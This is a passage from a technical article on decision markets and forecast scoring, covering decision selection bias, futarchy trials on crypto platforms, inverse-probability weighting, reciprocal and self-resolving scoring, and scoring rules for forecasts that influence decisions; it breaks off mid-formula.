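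Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* applies this to a board that knows more than the market. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a company is in one of two equally likely situations, and only the board knows which. In the first, its shares will be worth $100 if it dismisses its chief executive and $60 if it keeps him. In the second, they will be worth $110 if it dismisses him and $120 if it keeps him. Given what outsiders know, dismissal is better, with an average share value of $105 against $90 for keeping him. But the board will dismiss him in the first situation and keep him in the second, so the conditional prices will be $100 for dismissal and $120 for keeping him, and anyone who chooses the action with the higher price will keep him.

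Hanson proposes several ways to keep the board from deciding on information that the price doesn't reflect. The board should announce the time of its decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't worry that it will learn more before deciding. People who know what the board knows should be allowed to trade, so that the price already reflects their knowledge. The market should measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before that period. Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, so that some rejections don't depend on the expected outcome.

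Dynomight replied to the first of these with a harder case. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 everyone learns the nature of coin B, and on anything else nothing happens. The reveal and the close are equally likely to come first. If the reveal comes first, a B contract pays $1 with probability 0.59 and is otherwise cancelled. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B as long as its price is above A's, and it lands heads with probability 0.59. The contract therefore stands with probability 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 = 0.795 and pays with probability 0.59, so its fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents. Half the time, the market closes at that price and the organiser flips the worse coin. In this example the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the organiser would make the same mistake if coin A landed heads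 70% of the time.

Hanson proposes splitting an uncertain closing time into a series of decisions. Just before each possible close, the organiser would run markets on flipping A, flipping B, and waiting. The price of waiting then includes the value of learning more, which no longer adds a bonus to B's price. If the secret is certain to come out before the next decision, waiting leads to heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. The wait contract should trade near that, so traders can see that waiting is the best choice. This remedy requires a decision maker who is free to wait, which a city council facing a crisis may not be.

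### A bias that needs no secret

A broader objection needs neither the trick coin nor the well-informed board. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Everyone knows it would do slightly more harm than good, but traders may come to see approval of such extravagance as a sign of good times. Say good and bad times are equally likely, national welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad, and the bull lowers welfare by 2. If the chance of approval is 70% in good times and 30% in bad, expected welfare is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 2 = 92 with approval and 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86 with rejection, so the market approves the bull. In the same way, it might reject a useful bailout because approving one would suggest that a crisis was coming.

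On this account, the confounder is the traders' shared belief about what an approval signals, which needs no outside cause and can sustain itself. A trader who priced only the bull's real effect would lose money, while a trader with private knowledge of the economy would gain by using the belief to choose which branch to bet on. Overriding 5% of decisions at random would barely help, because it would move the 70% and 30% only to 69% and 31%.

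The argument assumes a link between approval and good times without showing how trading produces it. Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that isn't in the price. If the market makes the decision, then just before the close every trader can see both prices, and approval depends only on those prices. A trader who already knows what the prices reveal about the economy learns nothing more from the approval, so has no reason to pay extra for the bull. According to the objection, the bias should indeed shrink when everyone is well informed about the economy, but a market is least needed in that case.

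The two sides agree that a price set well before the decision can be far off, and that making the decision by lottery removes the bias. They disagree on whether traders reveal enough of what they know before the close for the bias to vanish in practice. Hanson calls the problem rare because, in his drawings of the board's situation, most of the possible relationships between the two share prices don't reverse the advice. But nobody has counted how often real decisions resemble those drawings. Hanson wrote that he hoped to run laboratory experiments on the problem.

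The disagreement also extends to what the price is for. When Dynomight asked Hanson whether prices converge to P(Y|do X), Hanson replied that they converge to whichever conditional probability wins bets, and that a decision maker should use the same one. He declined to say which one that was. A council that wants to know what a fare cut would do still needs to know whether the price estimates P(Y|do X).

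*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts when the decision maker always chooses the top-priced option, but that one can when the choice is partly random.

### Why prices on unlikely conditions are weak

Suppose a trader is sure that the bus contract, priced at 57 cents, is worth 62. The expected profit is 5/57, or about 9%, if the council cuts fares, and zero if it doesn't, because the trader gets a refund. The chance of a cut is 24%, so the overall expected profit is about 2%. If the council may decide at any time during the year, a savings account at 4% would earn more, so the price stays wrong. If the council votes next week, the trade can be worthwhile, because the trader's money is tied up for more than a few days only if fares are cut.

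The Manifold newsletter makes the same point with a question about war with Venezuela by 2030 under one of two equally likely presidents. Its writer would not bother to correct a price of 50% that should be 80%, but that trade would be worth making. It returns 60% on average if the condition holds and 30% overall, compared with about 17% from four years of interest at 4%. For a condition with a 13% chance, like Khamenei's departure, the overall return falls to 8%, and the trader should leave the money in the bank.

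Traders have limited attention as well as limited money. In *Replication Markets*, people bet on whether published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study, but the project could check only a few of the studies. *Replication Markets* (2020) warns that traders who can guess which studies the organisers will check may focus on those and neglect the others.

So errors persist when conditions are unlikely, and they probably make prices too high, for the same reason that traders would bid up the leg operation. This may have happened at Ford in the mid-2000s. The company ran internal markets on whether new car features would interest consumers if it tested them, and features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. One explanation is that traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. Another is that Ford didn't test some of the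 features and refunded those bets, which would have made low-priced contracts less risky than they looked.

### Trials with grants and tokens

Most of the field evidence comes from cryptocurrency projects, where token holders usually make decisions by vote. *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, an article from the crypto news outlet Blockworks, reports that several teams have explored markets as an alternative because many holders don't vote and the richest have the most say. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) separates markets that judge a proposal by the price of the project's own token from markets that use some other measure. Optimism, a blockchain network that gives out grants, ran the most informative trial of the second kind. From March to June 2025, a play-money market and the network's Grants Council each chose five projects from the same pool of 22, and each chosen project received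 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to raise the value of the assets users had deposited in the projects' software on the Superchain, a group of related blockchains.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades and 430 forecasters, the number left after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's picks. The two lists shared two projects, so the difference came from the other three on each list. Most of it came from one of the market's picks, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The worst performer on either list was also one of the market's picks.

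The prices were poor forecasts. The market predicted that its five winners would grow by about $239 million in total, but they grew by about $31 million. It predicted a $59 million gain for its top choice, Rocket Pool, which stayed at zero. Optimism suggests that play money let traders make wild predictions without risking real money, that the markets' opening settings may have anchored prices too high, and that some traders may have been trying to steer the grants. The ranking depended on differences much smaller than these errors. The market predicted $41.2 million for both the fifth and sixth projects, but only the fifth made its list of winners.

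A member of the Grants Council objected that the council made a bad control group because it had received little more than a list of names, with no information on how each project would use the money. The member suggested picking projects at random as a fairer comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. A more basic problem is that the market ranked projects by how much they would grow, so a project that would grow anyway could rank as high as one that needed the grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the effect of a grant on growth was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier trend. The trial may have found a decent way to pick growing projects, but it did not show that traders or council members could pick the projects that a grant would help.

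The Uniswap Foundation, which supports another crypto project, planned a successor with real money at stake. Its *Conditional Funding Markets* describes two grants of $450,000 each, again allocated by forecast growth in deposits.

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, is the main example of futarchy by token price. Each proposal creates two conditional versions of the token, one that counts if the proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the first version trades at least 3% above the second on average over a set period. Blockworks reported that at least a dozen teams had put up proposals, including Drift, Sanctum and Marinade, and noted that the method suits only decisions big enough to move the token's price. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reports that Sanctum's first market drew over 200 trades in three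 hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* records that six projects launched on MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter, and that the platform began lending some of its trading funds to decision markets to deepen them. These figures show that people use the system, but not whether it chose well, because nobody saw what would have happened if each proposal had gone the other way. Decisions also don't depend on the market alone, since any three of a group of six keyholders can cancel a proposal.

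A long averaging period leaves room for decision selection bias. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a request for $600,000 for a marketing campaign, made before anyone knows whether a big exchange will take part. If it does, which has a 20% chance, the campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders, and otherwise $100,000. On average the project would lose $280,000. But the proposal will mostly pass in cases where the exchange takes part and the project gains $600,000, so traders may price it high enough to pass. The post adds that even well-informed traders might buy as the price rises and sell near the threshold instead of correcting it. Proposers can also buy the passing token to push their proposal through, which is part of the wider problem of forecasters steering decisions.

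Traders have also bet on experiments that people run on themselves. One enthusiast opened Manifold markets on several possible randomised trials and then ran two, one on the Pomodoro method of working in timed bursts and one on vitamin D. The markets' log losses were 0.326 and 0.333, equivalent to giving about 72% to the result that happened. A 50% forecast has a log loss of 0.69. Two questions can't establish much, but the design is right for causal questions because chance, rather than the experimenter's motives, decides which days get the treatment.

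### Using a price to judge a model

A conditional price is a fair benchmark for a model's P(Y|X) when X happens. The builder records the price and the model's forecast at the same moment, waits for Y to resolve, and gives both a Brier or log score. After enough questions, the scores will show which is more accurate. The number of traders matters, since a pair of conditional questions with 11 forecasters is closer to a small survey than to a market. A price also needs more careful interpretation if a refund was likely when the builder recorded it.

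When X doesn't happen, the price is only the traders' opinion, and a model trained to match it would learn their distortions along with their knowledge. A model trained on Bailey's market in its first days would learn to give a 90% chance of heads to a coin whose true chance is 59%.

A market price is usable as an estimate of P(Y|do X) only if traders who know at least as much as the decider set it just before an announced decision, or if the bets settle only when the decision is made at random. Otherwise, a good model can be penalised for disagreeing with even a perfect market. In the bus city, accurate traders would price growth at 57 cents with a fare cut and 22 cents without one. A model that answered the council's question correctly would give 38% and 28%, so a builder who graded it against the market would record errors of 19 and 6 points.

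## Scoring a forecast when its condition may never happen

In the bus example, a council has a 24% chance of cutting fares. A builder who asks a model about 1,000 such cities will see what follows a cut in only about 240 of them. The builder can score only those 240, reword the question so that it always resolves, persuade some councils to decide by lottery, or score forecasters against each other instead of against outcomes. These methods differ in which probability they reward and how many cases they need. All of them are simplest when the forecast doesn't influence the decision, so we assume for now that it doesn't.

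### Scoring only when X happens

The simplest method works like a called-off bet: the organiser scores the forecast of growth given a cut only if the council cuts fares. A forecaster who reports q has an expected Brier loss of

P(X) × [P(Y|X) × (1 − q)² + (1 − P(Y|X)) × q²]

She can't change P(X), so she does best by minimising the part in square brackets, an ordinary expected Brier loss whose minimum is at q = P(Y|X). The method is therefore proper for the observational conditional, however unlikely X is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a similar example: people who judge whether ten studies would replicate have reason to be honest as long as somebody might repeat one of them. As with a called-off bet, though, the reward for effort shrinks as P(X) falls.

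The method is wrong for the council, which needs the interventional 38%, not the observational 57%:

| Report | Expected Brier loss in cities that chose to cut fares | Expected Brier loss if every city had to cut fares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 0.38 | 0.280 | 0.236 |

A forecaster who gives the council the right answer scores worse than one who gives it the wrong answer. Collecting more cases only makes the builder more confident in this wrong ranking.

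### Why selecting cases by outcome is different

The organiser can fairly discard the three quarters of forecasts about cities that didn't cut fares, because a score on a subset of cases rewards the probability of Y within that subset, and the question asks only about cities that cut fares. Choosing cases by outcome would distort the forecasts. If the organiser scored only the cities where ridership jumped, perhaps because those made the news, a forecaster who reports q would have a loss of (1 − q)², and her best report would be 100% whatever she believed.

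Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated the effect of scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes. They drew 10,000 random numbers, each from a bell curve whose centre changed from round to round. An honest forecaster knew the centre and reported it, while an "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5. Over all rounds, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that emphasise the extreme region but still count every round, including those in which a forecaster predicted an extreme that did not occur. Under one such score, the honest forecaster's loss was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575.

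Calibration checks have the same weakness. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that a supermarket's forecasts for items that sold nothing will always look too high, since nobody forecasts negative sales. Evaluators should group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows fuel prices and gives each fare-cutting city either a 70% or a 30% chance of ridership growth. Her average forecast for the cities where ridership grew was 63%, which looks too low. But ridership grew in 70% of the cities to which she gave a 70% chance.

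A builder can select by outcome without noticing, as when question writers work backwards from news stories about successful fare cuts. A condition such as "if the city keeps the cut for a full year" causes a related problem, because councils tend to abandon cuts that fail. The score is still proper for P(Y|X), but X carries information about Y that nobody has when the council votes.

### Asking for probabilities that always resolve

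The builder can avoid discarding forecasts by asking the model for P(X) and P(X and Y). If the council leaves fares alone, "the council cuts fares and ridership grows" resolves as no. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the conditional forecast, as it does with market prices.

Like a ratio of prices, this ratio is unreliable when X is rare, and the Brier score barely penalizes the errors. Opus 5 forecast a 1.5% chance of a pause on AI training and a 62% chance of a disaster given a pause, which implies a 0.93% chance of both. Suppose a forecaster with those beliefs mistakenly reports 0.43% for both. Her expected Brier loss rises by only 0.000025, but the implied conditional probability falls from 62% to 29%. An error of e in P(X and Y) moves the ratio by e / P(X), so here an error of half a percentage point moves it by 33 points. The log score is more sensitive to errors in small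 probabilities, and the same mistake raises her expected log loss by about 0.002.

The log score also shows how little this method adds. Suppose the forecaster spreads her probability over all four cases: cut and growth, cut without growth, growth without a cut, and neither. If the council cuts fares and ridership grows, her loss is

−ln P(X and Y) = −ln P(X) − ln P(Y|X)

This is her log score on whether the council would cut fares plus her log score on growth given a cut. Rewording the question therefore adds no evidence about P(Y|X), but it lets us score P(X) in every city and record how likely each decision was, which is useful for the next method.

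### Weighting cases by how likely they were

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the excess of fuel price spikes among cities that cut fares. It counts each resolved case by one over the chance that its condition would happen. For 100 cities:

| Fuel prices | Cities | Cities that cut fares | Weight of each | Weighted total | Weighted total with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 20 | 16 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 20 | 14 |
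| No spike | 80 | 8 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 80 | 24 |

After weighting, the 24 resolved cities represent all 100. Growth occurs in 38 of the weighted 100, so P(Y|do X) is 0.38. The method works for any weights of this kind because a city in a given fuel state resolves with probability P(X|fuel) and has weight 1/P(X|fuel). These cancel, so each fuel state counts in proportion to how common it is.

The builder can apply the same weights to Brier losses. Each city that cuts fares contributes (q − y)² / P(X|fuel), every other city contributes zero, and the builder averages over all the cities. The expected loss is 0.236 for a report of 38% and 0.272 for a report of 57%, so the forecaster with the right causal answer scores better.

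Weighting the cities makes the estimate noisier. Eight cities carry 80% of the weight, and if one of them has an unusual year, the estimate moves by ten points. The effective sample size, a standard measure equal to the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 12 cities instead of 24.

### Letting chance make some decisions

Weights are easy to calculate if chance made the decision, because the organiser knows the odds. Hanson, for example, proposes rejecting at random 5% of the changes that would otherwise have passed. Of 1,000 councils, 240 would vote to cut fares. The lottery reverses about 12 of those votes, and each reversed city gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so the 12 represent all 240. Ridership grows in 5.6 of the 12 on average, because fuel prices spiked in two thirds of them. It also grows in 168 of the 760 cities that voted against a cut. The weighted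 total, which the organiser can calculate without knowing anything about fuel prices, is 168 + 20 × 5.6 = 280 in 1,000, or 28%, which is exactly P(Y|do not X).

The estimate for cutting fares stays at 57%, because councils that would have voted no have no chance of cutting fares, and weighting cannot correct for that. Hanson acknowledges in *Decision Selection Bias* that his proposal gives good estimates only for not adopting a change. A council that compared 57% with 28% would still overstate the effect almost threefold. It should compare the cities that cut fares, at 57%, with the 12 reversed ones, at 47%. This gives the correct 10 points, but only for cities that wanted a cut. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to settle only on the random decisions. In this example they would, unless they were weighted, because adding the 12 cities to the 760 without weights moves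 the price only from 22.1 cents to 22.5.

Twelve cities are too few to measure a 10-point effect, because the standard error of the gap (roughly the typical size of its error) is 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 105 reversals, which requires 2,100 proposals that would have passed, and therefore about 8,700 council votes. Deciding each such proposal by coin toss needs only about 400 of them, but it reverses about 200 decisions that somebody wanted.

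An older version of Hanson's idea has the decision maker roll two dice and, on a double one, toss a coin to choose. This corrects the estimates for both choices, since a city that would have voted no sometimes cuts fares. But 1,000 councils would produce only about 28 such decisions, and Hanson thinks that adopting an unwanted change does far more harm than dropping a wanted one. The lottery also provides the kind of randomness that Chen and Kash's theorem requires for honest forecasts when the forecast influences the decision. In a simulated world, a builder can avoid the harm of random decisions by replaying the same moment under each choice.

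### When nobody knows the odds

Real councils don't publish the chance that they will cut fares, so the builder has to estimate it. Medical researchers have the most experience with this, because doctors want to know a patient's risk with and without a treatment, and records show only one of the two. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) discard the part of each patient's record after the patient departs from the treatment plan under study. They then weight the remaining records by one over the estimated chance of following the plan, given the patient's medical history.

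The method relies on four assumptions. The records must include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Every kind of patient must have some chance of following the plan, which statisticians call positivity. Following the plan by choice must have the same effect as following it under instruction. The model that estimates the weights must be correct.

In simulations where all four assumptions held, the weighted scores matched the true ones. Scoring only the patients who followed the plan, without weights, made a correct model of untreated risk look worse than a model that gave everyone the average risk. When Keogh and van Geloven broke the assumptions on purpose, the weighted scores were also wrong, but closer to the truth than the unweighted ones in 58 of 64 comparisons. Imperfect weights are probably better than none, at least for violations like the simulated ones.

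They also applied the method to 43,190 people waiting for liver transplants in the United States. The model estimated that the average risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, was 54% over three years without a transplant and 12% with one. By the weighted check, both averages were about right. But when the check compared pairs of patients, the model correctly identified who would fare worse 75% of the time without a transplant and only 56% of the time with one, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital could trust the averages but should not rely on the model to choose which patient would do best with a new liver.

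In the bus example, a builder who doesn't know about fuel prices gives every city the same weight, 1/0.24, and gets 57% again. A builder who knows about them but thinks that 20% of cities without a spike cut fares, when only 10% do, gets 43% after rescaling the weights. Positivity fails if some councils would never cut fares. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average effect over everyone may then be impossible to estimate, so analysts have to choose a different target. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found no support in its medical data for positivity or for the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Its main checks assumed that the estimated treatment effects were correct, which is part of what a check should establish.

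Policy forecasts are harder still, because a government makes thousands fewer comparable decisions than a transplant registry records. The weights could come from the forecasters' own P(X), collected just before each vote. This would work only if the forecasters knew everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. Forecasters who followed fuel prices would correctly give 80% and 10%, while those who ignored them would give 24% everywhere.

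### When nothing will ever resolve

Some questions have no usable outcome because the decision happens only once or the answer won't be known for fifty years. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides proven forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Because scoring needs no outcome, the organiser can ask about P(Y|do X) directly. Karger and colleagues told participants to assume that each policy took effect immediately, so that nobody would wonder what had led to its adoption.

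Forecasters rewarded for agreeing may agree on something other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each agreement is stable, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always models carefully, the others can win only by doing the same, provided that careful modelling leads everyone to the same answer.

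Even diligent forecasters may leave relevant information out of their forecasts. Someone who has read an important article in a language that few people know scores better by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

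They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some expected a Brier score, some expected a reciprocal score against a panel of superforecasters, and a control group expected no score. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the truth, although it did slightly worse when the comparison included participants' whole ranges. Lehmann objects that this differed slightly from the method Karger and colleagues proposed, because participants predicted a separate expert panel instead of each other. They may have treated the experts as a stand-in for the truth. The panel also expected to be scored against real outcomes, so the experiment doesn't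 show what happens when nobody does.

The second test was closer to real use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths for that year, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the largest reduction, over 40,000 deaths, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost no deaths that year.

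The teams read the same news and the same epidemiological models, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Their median forecast for 2020 without new policies was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the largest policy effect they predicted, though an error in the baseline can cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from another. Later studies also found that banning large gatherings did little, but they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

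### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast as the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser then pays each earlier forecaster for how far she moved the forecast towards the final one. If the final probability is r, the previous forecast was p and hers is q, she receives

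r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

She earns 0.076 if she moves the forecast from 40% to 55% and the market ends at 60%, and nothing if she leaves it at 40%.

The design works because later forecasters know everything an earlier forecaster knows and more. If she is honest and they believe her, she should expect the final forecast to equal her own probability on average. She is still tempted to exaggerate, because they would believe the exaggeration too. The organiser therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee, so that at least k people with fresh information forecast after anyone who is scored. By the formula in the paper, if each forecaster has a private clue that is right 90% of the time, k = 11 keeps the expected final forecast within one percentage point of her honest belief. If the clues are right only 70% of the time, the same bound requires k = 45.

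The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior beliefs, and hold clues that are independent once the truth is fixed. Each clue must also lead to a different belief and carry some minimum amount of information without being too decisive. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that honesty depends on the shared prior. Copies of a single language model would share a prior, but their clues probably wouldn't be independent, because the copies have the same training and so make the same mistakes. Forecasters earn nothing if they all repeat the previous forecast, which removes one easy way to cheat.

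In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose instead resolving the market on evidence that traders submit, so that outsiders can inspect the basis for the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding forecasts that nobody can check and found too little evidence to recommend any of them for policy use yet, partly because participants struggle to understand how they work.

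### Choosing a method

Unless otherwise noted, the sample sizes in the table are for distinguishing a forecaster who reports 57% in the bus example from one who reports 38%. Each is the approximate number of cities at which the gap between their average scores reaches two standard errors.

| Method | Probability it rewards | Suitable case | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only when X happens | Observational | The user is watching the decision, and X is fairly common | 500 cities, of which 120 cut fares |
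| Four-way forecast with the log score | Observational, plus the chance of X | The user also wants to know how likely the decision is | 500 cities |
| Separate forecasts of X and of "X and Y", with the Brier score | Observational, as a ratio | X is common | 1,000 cities |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Interventional | Many similar decisions with known or well-estimated odds | 900 cities |
| Coin toss for every decision | Interventional | Cheap, reversible decisions | 210 cities |
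| Random reversal of 5% of accepted changes | Interventional for "not X" only | An organisation that approves many proposals | 2,100 accepted proposals to measure a 10-point effect with a standard error of 5 points |
| Reciprocal scoring | Whatever the other group is likely to say | One-off or very distant questions | No outcomes, and two teams of about 12 proven forecasters |
| Self-resolving market | Whatever the last forecaster is likely to say | One-off questions on which many people hold separate information | No outcomes, and 11 to 45 forecasters beyond those with a score |

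## Honest forecasts when the forecast sways the decision

The scoring methods so far assume that the forecast does not influence the decision. But a council that pays for a forecast usually means to act on it, so the forecaster can raise her score by steering the council towards whichever option is easier to predict, as well as by predicting well.

A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts that change what consumers do and crime forecasts that change where police patrol. An unconditional forecast of bus ridership is performative if the council reads it before voting on fares. Asking for a separate forecast under each fare option mostly removes this effect, because each forecast takes the vote as given, and a forecast could affect ridership mainly through the vote. But the council chooses an option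 by comparing the forecasts, so the forecaster can still influence the vote by misstating one of them.

### How a lie can raise the score

The standard example comes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson retells. A decision maker has two options and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. Option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25, and the forecaster knows this. Papers on this problem usually treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. If she is honest, the decision maker takes option 1, and her expected score is

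0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If she says that option 1 has only a 0.2 chance, the decision maker takes option 2, for which her forecast is honest, and her expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

Her score improves, the chance of success halves, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries option 1.

Under the log and Brier scores, an honest forecaster expects to do worst on a 50% event and better as the probability approaches 0 or 1. With a yes-or-no outcome, her interests therefore conflict with the decision maker's when the best option's chance of success is closer to 50% than a worse option's. In the bus city, the chance of ridership growth after a fuel price spike is 70% with a fare cut and 60% without, so the forecaster and the council both prefer the cut. Without a spike, the chances are 30% and 20%. The council still prefers the cut, but the forecaster expects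 a better score if fares stay the same, because the outcome is then more predictable.

Conditional markets have the same problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar price, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because traders are scored only on the chosen investment and she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction.

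Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision maker doesn't have to say which ones she wants. The proof rules out even the modest goal of quasi-strict properness, which requires that the decision maker takes the best option, the forecaster is honest about that option, and the forecaster gains nothing by lying about the others. There are three ways around the result, and each drops one of its assumptions.

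### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that the decision maker always takes the best-looking option. Instead, she takes every option with some probability and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option she took, as in inverse-probability weighting. Suppose she takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5%. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of the expected scores on the two options, whichever one the forecast makes look better. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the sum is −1.255 for an honest forecast and −1.479 for one that understates option 1 as 0.2.

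The same method works in a market. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, if an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, its contract pays $20 instead of $1 when the organiser picks that option and it succeeds. Buyers get no refund if the organiser picks another option. These rules would also remove the premium on the coin whose nature traders learn before the market closes, and its contract would trade at 59 cents.

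A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every option must leave some randomness in her choice. Suppose some set of forecasts would lead her never to take a particular option. Two experts who disagree only about that option would expect the same score as each other from any report, so the same report would be best for both, but it cannot be honest for both. Chen and colleagues prove this for markets and show that exceptions are rare with a single expert. Their guarantee of honest forecasts also assumes that a trader considers only her current forecast. Someone who can trade twice may mislead the others and then profit by correcting them.

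In the example, randomising lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 48.75%. It does far more harm when one of the options is a disaster. Few people would carry out a catastrophic option just because a random draw selected it, and forecasters who doubt that the decision maker would do so have no reason to forecast its results honestly. Making the probability tiny doesn't help someone training a model, because an option with a one-in-a-million chance comes up about once in a million decisions, and the model gets no feedback on it until then.

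### Paying for results

A company can also give an expert a share of the profits and ask which option to take. This payment isn't symmetric, because the company has to say which outcomes it prefers. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what such payments can and cannot achieve.

For a yes-or-no outcome, one suitable score is

μy − μ²/2

Here μ is the expert's reported chance that the recommended option succeeds, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if not. The expert in effect buys shares that each pay $1 on success, at a price that starts at zero and rises as he buys more. He stops when the price reaches the probability he believes, so the number he buys reveals that probability. If the true chance is p, an honest report earns p²/2 on average, which increases with p. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert expects 0.125 from recommending option 1 and 0.031 from recommending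 option 2. Exaggerating option 1's chance to 0.6 would lower his expected score from 0.125 to 0.12. With a yes-or-no outcome, this score is half of the Brier score, plus a bonus for success.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this approach can elicit only the best action and the expected value of taking it. That is enough if the council only wants to know whether ridership will grow by 10%, but not if it wants probabilities for ten levels of ridership, because any reward for getting them right would favour actions with predictable results. Under a common version of the Brier score, an accurate forecaster earns 1 for an action that is certain to lead to the worst outcome, but an average of only 0.1 for one that makes ten outcomes equally likely.

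If experts could profit when the project fails, they would have a reason to recommend a project they expect to fail. So they can't bet against it, as traders can in an ordinary market. The general scheme also pays experts whose information is useless to the decision maker.

Giving a human consultant a share of the profits is an ordinary contract, but doing the same for an AI system means training it to pursue a goal. Hudson objects that it is hard to specify what people want, and that an outcome might change the decision maker's preferences or her ability to report them honestly. An argument for rewarding results is that the decision maker only has to value the outcome that occurred, whereas choosing between detailed forecasts means comparing many outcomes that might occur.

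Two experts can also divide the work. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert recommends an action and is paid in proportion to the result. The other forecasts what will follow from that action and receives a Brier score. The second expert has no influence on the choice, so an ordinary proper score is enough to keep her honest.

None of these schemes deals with a forecaster who cares what the decision maker does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks about the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can offset the forecaster's bias with payments that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, form a proper score. If she doesn't know how large that benefit is, she can only limit how much the bias harms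 her decision.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and lets the decision maker always take the best option, but uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is her own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others on the option taken:

S_i = s(p_i) − [sum of s(p_j) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1)

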